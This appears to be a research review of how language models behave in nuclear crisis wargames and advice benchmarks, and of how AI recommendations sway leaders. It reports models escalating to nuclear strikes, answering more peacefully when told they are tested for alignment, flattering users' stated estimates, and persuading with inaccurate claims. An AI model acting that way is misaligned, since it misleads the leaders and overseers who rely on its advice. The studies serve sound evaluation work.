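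In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed. The models chose from 30 actions described only in words. Payne gave each action a hidden score, from -95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

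The table shows how many of its 14 games each model took to each level.

| Highest level reached | What it involves | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Warnings, forward deployment or a test explosion | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use (450 or more) | A nuclear strike on a military target | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat (850 or more) | A threat to destroy major cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
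| Strategic war (1,000) | An attack on the capital and population centres | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level for tactical use in 95 per cent of games and the level for strategic threats in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear attacks happened three times, and only Gemini deliberately chose one. The 95 per cent figure is therefore not the share of crises in which AI chose nuclear war. The other two all-out attacks came from a rule that simulated accidents. When a player took a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a series of tactical strikes in the other, although some of the paper's footnotes describe it as having chosen all-out war.

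The 95 per cent figure for tactical use may also overstate how often models fired nuclear weapons. On Payne's scale, a threat to destroy cities scores higher than an actual tactical strike, so a model could make the threat, fire nothing and still be counted. Payne reports three instances of models making such threats before any nuclear use. Accidents may have pushed other players past the threshold for tactical use. Even so, the models used nuclear weapons far more often than human leaders, who have not used one in war since 1945.

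The game's rules rewarded aggression. On each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a side that got far enough ahead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won.

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in. A simpler possible explanation is that, under the game's scoring, a player who made a concession would usually lose territory at once. Although the models could not see the scores, they could see territory changing hands.

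Some of the prompts also pushed the models towards nuclear use. One scenario told the player that the enemy might launch within hours and that "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations". Gemini launched its deliberate all-out attack on the fourth turn of this scenario. In another game with the same scenario, Claude wrote that its intelligence about the enemy had significant gaps. It opened by returning its forces to their starting positions and eventually won, so the prompt did not dictate the choice. But a model that takes an alarming briefing literally would be a dangerous adviser when the briefing is wrong, as the one about the Chinese ship was.

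GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when it faced a deadline. Without a deadline, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in one of six games and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in all eight games and won six. In one of these, a contest over mineral rights that would expire on turn 15, it was behind on the last turn. It ordered a tactical nuclear strike, writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won the game.

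The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. But real crises often have deadlines, and some are artificial. If an aide tells a model that the president must act by midnight, it would be sensible to ask again without the deadline to see whether the advice changes.

### Models asked for a recommendation

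In the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark of August 2026, Jensen and colleagues asked models to recommend what a named country should do, which is closer to advising than playing a leader is. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the countries and the framing to make 9,514 prompts, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models.

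A model could recommend holding back, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. Gemini recommended holding back more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent.

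The results differ from Payne's partly because the two studies count differently. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted a whole game as nuclear if either player crossed the nuclear threshold once. An average game had about 16 turns, or 32 choices between the two players. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 48 per cent of games would include at least one. The scoring and the more desperate scenarios probably explain much of the remaining difference.

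Each model answered every escalation prompt five times. For 24 per cent of these prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42 per cent.

A model's caution in one area did not carry over to another. Claude was among the most restrained models on escalation, but it recommended against cooperating with arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven. GLM and Gemini advised against cooperation about 70 per cent of the time. Every model almost always advised countries against seeking their own nuclear weapons. A government that tested a model only on whether to attack would learn little about how the model might advise on an agreement to end the crisis.

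Recommendations varied greatly with the country whose leader faced the crisis, although the scenarios were otherwise the same. On average, the eight models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But advice that assumes a country will follow its declared policy may be less useful to a leader who is deciding whether to change it.

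An earlier foreign policy benchmark from CSIS gave almost the opposite result. According to Elbaum and Panter, researchers put 400 scenarios to seven models, which were most aggressive when acting for the United States or Britain. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results may differ because the earlier benchmark covered escalation in general, along with intervention, cooperation and alliances. A model could be readier to recommend air strikes for the United States while reserving nuclear threats for North Korea. The benchmark also tested older models. Given both results, it would be unsafe to assume that models favour either restraint or force for Western countries.

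### How users can reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter think that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can reduce escalation themselves. They reran the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' wargame with Mistral-7B, a small, freely available model. They changed either the temperature or the instructions, and ran each variation ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
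|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to write about balancing its goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to write about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The summary of research had little effect. The model escalated much less when it had to write out its thoughts about risk or de-escalation before choosing an action. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation instruction, but they were already rare, at 0.08 per country per run, or about six across all ten runs.

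These are large effects for such simple changes, but a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a better decision. As Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, the game does not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A country that let a neighbour seize its territory could get a very low score. The strongest instruction also told the model what kind of answer to look for, so the result mainly shows that the model followed it. A staff member who wanted a war could presumably ask the model how to show strength instead.

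The study tested only one model, so its percentages are limited evidence about others. Elbaum and Panter reply that they chose it as a hard test, because it had less safety training than commercial models and they expected it to escalate more. That is a reasonable argument that the method could work on other models. But a model that escalates a lot also has more room to improve, so the reductions could be smaller in one that is already cautious. An extra question about de-escalation is worth asking for an option paper, as long as the leader can see that the staff added it.

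### From playing a leader to advising one

Most of the models in these experiments played a leader, which is the biggest problem with using the results to judge AI advisers. A model told to win a contest may order a strike that it would warn a president against. Payne replies that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He presents his games as a way to study strategy and to learn how models reason before governments rely on them more. The games can serve that purpose, but they can't show how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president.

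Payne's games are more relevant to another use of AI, predicting what a foreign leader will do. The CIA reportedly has a chatbot that does this with virtual presidents and prime ministers. Claude's forecasts were the most accurate in the tournament, but on turn 11 of one 12-turn game, when it was close to victory, it took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings shortly before a devastating attack. In these cases Claude and Gemini noticed the danger but still forecast restraint, a mistake human analysts also make. But they were predicting other models, and nobody knows how accurately they would predict people.

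Another common objection is that the models choose from fixed lists of actions, while a real adviser can propose something that isn't on the list. Jensen and colleagues reply that leaders also choose from prepared options, and that fixed answers make it possible to compare hundreds of thousands of responses. They agree that the format leaves out private messages, talks with allies and requests for more information. The objection is weaker against Payne's study, because his list included eight ways to back down, and his scoring is a bigger problem.

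It is also hard to call a model too aggressive without knowing what people would do in its place. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, because experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need a wide range of experts. Lamparth and colleagues provide the best comparison here, but their experts also knew they were playing a game, and the group leaned towards an American point of view.

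*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with graduate students at American universities. The students had played through crises over Taiwan, the Arctic and the Middle East, as well as an American wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' 17 to 33 per cent of the time, about as often as the models' choices did in the second round. But each country's choices came from a single group of students, and another group might have disagreed with them as often as the models did.

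Models may also behave differently because they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to act as a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war. Each prompt gave the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military casualties and economic cost as either low or high. The models' average willingness to go to war was 20.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. When Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3. Every model's score fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped from 26.8 to almost zero.

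Without the added sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were being deceptive, and his experiment can't separate the effect of being tested from that of the words "human values", which a model could take as an instruction. But a government that openly tests a model's ethics could get more peaceful answers than its officials would get in a crisis. If the chance of success matters this much when the sentence is absent, an overconfident military forecast could also easily turn a model's advice towards war.

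Finally, developers replace models within months, so a ranking of models by aggressiveness goes out of date quickly. Payne expected newer versions to replace the models he tested soon, and by September 2026 Chupilkin was testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. It is safer to base policy on two findings that have appeared in several generations of models, that models differ from one another and that their answers change greatly when the situation or instructions change.

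| Study | What the model did | Human comparison | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Played eight countries | None | Early models could escalate suddenly, even from a neutral start |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Simulated a team advising the president | 48 expert teams | Overall similarity to experts can hide differences on particular actions |
| Elbaum and Panter | Played eight countries | None | Simple changes can reduce escalation in one small model |
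| Payne | Played a nuclear-armed leader | None | A model that is restrained in one scenario may be aggressive in another |
| Solopova and colleagues | Chose actions for governments and organisations | Groups of students | Agreement with people at the start of a crisis may not last |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommended an action to a named country | None | Models recommend nuclear threats far more often than nuclear use, and the country matters |
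| Chupilkin | Rated its willingness to start a war | None | Telling a model about a test can change the result |

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark is the best evidence of the seven on what a model might recommend to a leader, but the models it tested were given no intelligence reports and no follow-up questions. Jensen and colleagues say that governments should separately test the systems their officials use, with the same system prompts, documents and tools. A government's own advisers could also answer the test questions, to show whether the model recommended force more often than they did.

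## How a machine recommendation shifts a leader's judgement

A model's recommendation of force matters only if it changes what the leader thinks. Psychologists have long measured how far people shift their judgements towards advice, and political scientists have more recently done the same for AI advice on military tasks. People in these experiments sometimes accept a machine's wrong answers and sometimes reject its correct ones.

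### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the pull of a first number or proposal on later judgement. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. A 55-point difference in an irrelevant number therefore shifted the median estimate by 20 points, or about 36 per cent as much.

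Professional experience doesn't remove the effect. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter in an invented case. Those who rolled a nine gave almost eight months on average, and those who rolled a three gave just over five.

Automation bias comes from checking a machine's output too little. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, divide it into errors of commission, when people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. If a chatbot's answer leaves out a vital strait and the leader therefore never asks about it, the leader has made an error of omission.

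Suppose a chatbot tells a leader that there is a 70 per cent chance of enemy retaliation. Anchoring occurs if the figure still raises the leader's own estimate after an aide explains that it was a typing error. A general's guess of 70 per cent could have the same effect. Automation bias occurs if the leader accepts the figure because a computer produced it, without asking what it is based on. Checking the evidence helps against automation bias, but it may do little about anchoring, because the leader already has the number in mind.

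### Weight of advice

Researchers usually measure the influence of numerical advice with a simple ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a leader puts the chance of enemy retaliation at 30 per cent, sees a model's estimate of 70 per cent, and settles on 50 per cent, the leader has given the model's estimate a weight of (50 − 30) / (70 − 30), or 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the leader ignored the model and 1 if the leader adopted its estimate. In most experiments, people give advice from other people a weight of about 0.3 to 0.4.

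A weight of 0.5 can be right. If the leader and the model make independent errors, and neither leans in one direction, the best weight on the model's estimate depends on the squares of their typical errors. When both are equally accurate, it is 0.5. If the leader usually misses by 20 points and the model by 10, it is 20² / (20² + 10²), or 0.8. For wars, nobody has enough past forecasts to work out either error, so leaders can't calculate the best weight, even though they can calculate how much the model moved them.

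The ratio also misses some kinds of influence. If a leader estimates 30 and the model gives the same figure, the leader may become much more confident in it. That is an important change, but the ratio can't be calculated because it would require dividing by zero. The ratio also can't be used for questions without numerical answers, such as whether to escort merchant ships. For those, researchers count how often people change their answers.

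### Friend or enemy

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how recommendations affect people's judgement in a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random. The survey attributed it to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

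Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Describing the adviser as well tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points, whether it was an AI or a human. Familiarity with AI made a larger difference. The modelled chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 19 per cent for the least familiar people, peaked at 29 per cent for those in the middle, and fell to 22 per cent for the most familiar. Confidence mattered too. People who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

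Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak of the curve as automation bias, but they counted every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right. The curve therefore shows who relies on AI advice, but not whether they rely on it too much. Even so, a leader who often uses a chatbot and knows little about how it works could well be near the peak.

Kahn and colleagues later measured responses to good and bad advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, where people could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public group about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for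 a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public group hardly distinguished between the two advisers.

The researchers suspect that the cadets' training explains this, but say they can't prove it. The members of the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets did, and came from nine countries with different armies and attitudes to AI.

The cadets reportedly rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, about as often as the public. This figure is probably much too high. It represents 229 of 516 trials, but the advice was correct in only about half of them. There were only two possible answers, so correct advice could contradict a cadet only if the cadet's first answer was wrong. To reject correct advice 229 times, the cadets would have had to get nearly nine in ten of the aircraft in those trials wrong at first, after identifying 77 per cent correctly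 during practice. The count probably includes many cases in which cadets already had the right answer and didn't need to change it.

### When people prefer algorithms

People sometimes reject a machine's good advice, a problem researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. They write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected this. The US Navy's inquiry described a narrower error. The system showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Trusting a machine too much is also dangerous. In 2003, errors by the Patriot missile system's automated identification, and crews' habit of leaving the missile system on automatic settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three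 allied airmen.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015) asked people to bet on forecasts of outcomes such as business students' success. People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts and err were less likely to choose it over a human, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They seemed to forgive the human's larger errors more easily. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

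Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference, which they called "algorithm appreciation". In one experiment, people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then received the same advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. On average, they moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

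These results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail and Dietvorst's had. The conditions for appreciation largely hold for a leader using a chatbot, who can adjust or ignore any part of its answer and will rarely see it clearly proved wrong about a war. A public failure like the one over the Chinese ship could instead make officials distrust even sound advice.

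Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. People presumably stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. If so, a better model could make fewer mistakes while its users caught a smaller share of them.

### Advice in conversation

A language model gives reasons for its recommendation and can answer every objection, whereas an algorithm that labels an aircraft as hostile gives only the label. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Both tried to persuade online survey participants, so the study doesn't show that AI can persuade experts.

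Across four experiments, the researchers collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

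The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

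Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would be reassuring in an election campaign, but a leader who has to decide by morning would act while the effect was still near its peak. The AI had instructions to persuade, which a leader's chatbot normally would not, although a leader who asks it for the case for a blockade is also requesting one-sided persuasion.

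Fluent explanations can raise trust even when nobody is trying to persuade. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read a model's explanations overestimated how accurate its answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made its 308 participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers.

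Staff may also check an AI adviser's output less the longer they use it. According to Defense One, researchers at the Wharton business school found in January 2026 that people using language models spend less and less time examining the results or applying their own judgement. In a crisis, a staff member who opens every source in the first week may open none by the third.

Expertise only partly protects people from being swayed by a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 per cent right and the most experienced 46 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues found a weaker pattern in conversations, where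 AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points with people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points with those who knew more.

A president with thirty years in politics may be an expert on parliamentary votes but a beginner on Iranian missile crews. The mammography results suggest that a chatbot's errors would be most dangerous on questions about the missile crews, which the president is also more likely to ask.

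### From cadets and the public to leaders

Horowitz and Kahn defend testing members of the public partly by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and that officials often respond to experiments much as the public does. The first argument doesn't apply to a decision to go to war. Some researchers have tested people closer to that decision, though no published experiment seems to have included a serving head of government.

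Logg and colleagues found that professionals who worked on national security for the US government gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments that asked American national security experts about crises between states. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI rather than people had analysed the intelligence. They were also more willing to retaliate for an accident that killed American troops if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators.

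Experts' caution about AI analysis might prevent a war over a false report or delay the response to a real attack, and the experiment can't show which would be more common. Their caution depends on knowing that AI did the analysis, and readers of the report about the Chinese ship didn't know this at first. The experiments took place before ChatGPT's release, so experts who now use chatbots every day may be less wary.

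Christopher Whyte ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals, according to his university, Virginia Commonwealth University. He compared three conditions: no AI, AI as an aid, and AI with the authority to make decisions. When AI was in charge, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. When it was only an aid, they behaved much more as they would in a traditional crisis. A chatbot on a leader's phone is an aid, so it may not prompt the extra caution that an official "AI commander" would.

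Leaders may also have more confidence in their own judgement than most people in these studies. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who had done well in practice changed their answers less. But confidence, unlike a good practice score, is often not a sign of skill. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found them overconfident. An overconfident leader might dismiss a model's advice against a plan and accept advice in favour of it.

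The studies of professionals suggest that officials will more often give too little weight than too much to advice they know comes from AI. This is only weak evidence that leaders won't rely on AI too much. The experimenters chose the AI adviser and presented its advice once, while a leader picks the chatbot, presumably likes it, and can keep asking until satisfied with the answer.

### Remedies

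Researchers have measured the effects of several possible remedies, though not on leaders.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Brief training | Two minutes reduced officials' overconfidence (Friedman) | The effect on their use of AI advice is unknown |
| Links to sources | People relied less on wrong answers (Kim and colleagues) | Someone has to open them, and secrecy may prevent it |
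| Short, slow answers | AI lost its advantage over coached debaters (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Fifty words leave little room for caveats |

Adding an explanation is a less promising remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get users to verify an answer independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

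Chivvis and Kavanagh's report for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests that an AI assistant could stop leaders from anchoring on the first option they hear by making sure they consider the alternatives. That could work if a general has already proposed an air strike, but if the assistant's list comes first, leaders could anchor on the option at the top.

The most useful remedy for an individual leader is probably to write down an estimate, the main reason for it and what evidence would change it before reading the model's answer. This keeps the model's answer from influencing the first estimate. It also helps the leader see the model's influence, because a leader who ends at 50 per cent may not otherwise remember starting at 30.

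Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Their 199 participants had to replace ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Taken together, the three methods reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a busy leader may well abandon the practice.

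Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found a drawback to having people answer before they see an AI's answer. In *Who Goes First?*, an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They may have become anchored on their own answers. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

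Forming a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation therefore seems to reduce the machine's influence without making people better at recognising when it is right. This is usually still worthwhile for decisions on war, because nobody has shown that any model forecasts an enemy's response better than a government's own experts. It would not be worthwhile for counting missile launchers if tests had shown the software to be more accurate than people.

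An AI recommendation may sway leaders more than the aircraft experiments suggest. Everyone in those experiments answered before seeing any advice, so the results don't measure how strongly people follow a recommendation they see first. A leader who opens an option paper with an AI-drafted recommendation on page one has no earlier answer to defend.

Leaders are less likely to become attached to their first estimate if they write it as a range, such as 20 to 40 per cent, and keep it private until they have read the advice. They can then change their minds without embarrassment in front of colleagues. They should also leave the estimate out of what they type into the chatbot, because language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants tended to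 adapt their answers to opinions that users had expressed. If a leader's question includes an estimate of 30 per cent, a reply of 35 may look like independent confirmation when the model has only stayed close to the number in the prompt.

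## Groupthink and an AI voice in a cabinet discussion

After forming a private judgement, a leader has to discuss it with the principals, who may correct a mistake or come to share it. *Groupthink*, by the psychologist Irving Janis, gives the best-known explanation of how such discussions fail. Janis began with a question John F. Kennedy asked after the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961: "How could we have been so stupid?" He blamed groupthink, a cohesive group's drive for agreement at the expense of critical appraisal. He ruled out stupidity because the planners included some of the most gifted people in American government.

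### Janis's theory

Janis expected groupthink mainly in cohesive groups, whose members value belonging. Poor organisation makes it more likely, for example when members have similar backgrounds and hear little outside advice, or when the leader promotes a favourite plan and nobody insists on a method for comparing it with others. Stress adds to the risk, especially after a recent failure or when members see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

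Irving Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe that the group can't fail and that its cause is moral. They explain away warnings and see the enemy as weak or stupid. They keep doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information away from the leader.

Groupthink results in a poor decision process. The group considers few options and does not settle what it wants to achieve. It neglects the risks of its favourite plan and never reconsiders the options it dismissed early. It seeks little expert advice, prefers facts that support the plan and prepares nothing in case the plan fails. Such a group can still be lucky, so a good outcome doesn't prove that the discussion was sound.

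### The Bay of Pigs

On 17 April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days and captured nearly 1,200. Kennedy's advisers had left basic assumptions unchecked, including what the Joint Chiefs meant by a "fair chance" of success. The exiles could supposedly escape to the Escambray mountains if the landing failed, but the mountains were about 80 miles away, beyond a swamp.

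Several participants later explained why they had said so little. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, had opposed the invasion in memos but raised only a few timid questions in the meetings. He wrote that he "bitterly reproached" himself afterwards, though he thought objecting would mainly have earned him "a name as a nuisance". Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, had told him the president had made up his mind and everyone should now help. The speechwriter Theodore Sorensen reported that officials did not press their doubts, partly because they feared looking soft.

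Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had been an infantry colonel and thought the exiles had no chance. In his memoirs he wrote that he did not tell Kennedy this because he was no longer in the military. Rusk also refused to let his department's intelligence chief have experts study the plan, citing secrecy.

Self-censorship and mindguarding are easy to find in these accounts, but nearly all the accounts date from after the failure, when officials had good reason to remember having doubts. Schlesinger's memos are stronger evidence because he wrote them before the Bay of Pigs landing.

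### What survives of the theory

Later researchers rejected much of Janis's explanation. In the 1990s, Roderick Kramer reexamined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified records and new memoirs, and found that much of this evidence did not support Janis. He argued that Kennedy worried mainly about domestic politics, since cancelling a plan inherited from Dwight Eisenhower could have made him look weak on Castro. If so, Kennedy might have made the same mistake alone. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) gives the group a larger role, and suggests that a "runaway norm" took hold among the advisers of both Kennedy and Richard Nixon.

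Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing political group dynamics*, tested the theory by having coders describe historical decision groups with a standard set of statements. The descriptions broadly matched Janis's division of the cases into good and bad decision-making. But faults in organisation and procedure predicted groupthink, while cohesion and stress did not. Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow reached a similar result in a study of 19 crises. They later reformulated the theory around how leaders structure a group and how the group handles information.

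Laboratory support for groupthink theory is weak. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) found only a small body of experiments and case studies, most of which supported the theory only in part. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables. The leader's behaviour has more support than most of them. In an experiment reported in *Testing the groupthink model* (Richardson Ahlfinger and Esser, 2001), groups whose leaders promoted their own solution discussed fewer facts and decided faster.

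It therefore seems safer to worry about leaders who show their preferences early, and groups with no procedure for testing those preferences, than about advisers who like each other too much. AI could make both problems worse. A president who opens a meeting by reading out a chatbot's recommendation has promoted a solution, and may believe that the group has heard from an outsider.

### Facts that only one member knows

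A group can also fail even when nobody is afraid to speak. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided his good points among the members, so that each saw only a few, 18 per cent did. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

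By chance alone, a fact that every minister knows is more likely to come up in discussion than a fact only one knows. Suppose each of five ministers has an independent 30 per cent chance, an illustrative figure, of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to only one minister has a 30 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact known to all five has an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵). Colleagues can then confirm the shared fact, which makes it more persuasive, but nobody can back up the minister who raises the private one.

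An AI adviser with every department's papers would seem to solve the problem of ministers not sharing what they know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks, in which a group must combine facts held by different members to reach the right answer. A single model with all the facts was right 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 30.1 per cent when the facts were divided among several copies of a model that could talk to one another. The copies could use facts that others shared, but they rarely asked for them. One model that reads every paper should therefore work better than a separate model in each department.

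The figure of 80.7 per cent overstates the models' ability, though, because Li and colleagues generated most of the tasks automatically and kept only those that GPT-4.1 could usually solve when given all the facts. The models also read short lists of facts, whereas real government papers repeat one another.

Repetition can mislead a model. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on pairs of conflicting claims. The models generally favored claims from governments over those from newspapers, and claims from newspapers over those from individuals, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that paraphrases of the same evidence can also sway answers, though larger models tend to be steadier. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized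 Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) found that ordinary AI summaries covered some documents better than others depending on where they appeared in the input.

If ten planning papers said that the exiles could escape to the mountains and one map showed the swamp, a model asked for a summary might well repeat the escape plan. Staff would probably do better to ask the model for every claim that appears in only one document and could change the decision. Nobody seems to have published a test of this method on government files. It would miss anything officials never wrote down.

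### Do groups restrain hawks?

Even a group that shares all its facts may judge them badly. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large group experiments on biases that tend to make people favour force: reactive devaluation (thinking less of a peace offer because the enemy made it), a readiness to gamble when facing a loss, and a tendency to assume that an opponent did harm on purpose.

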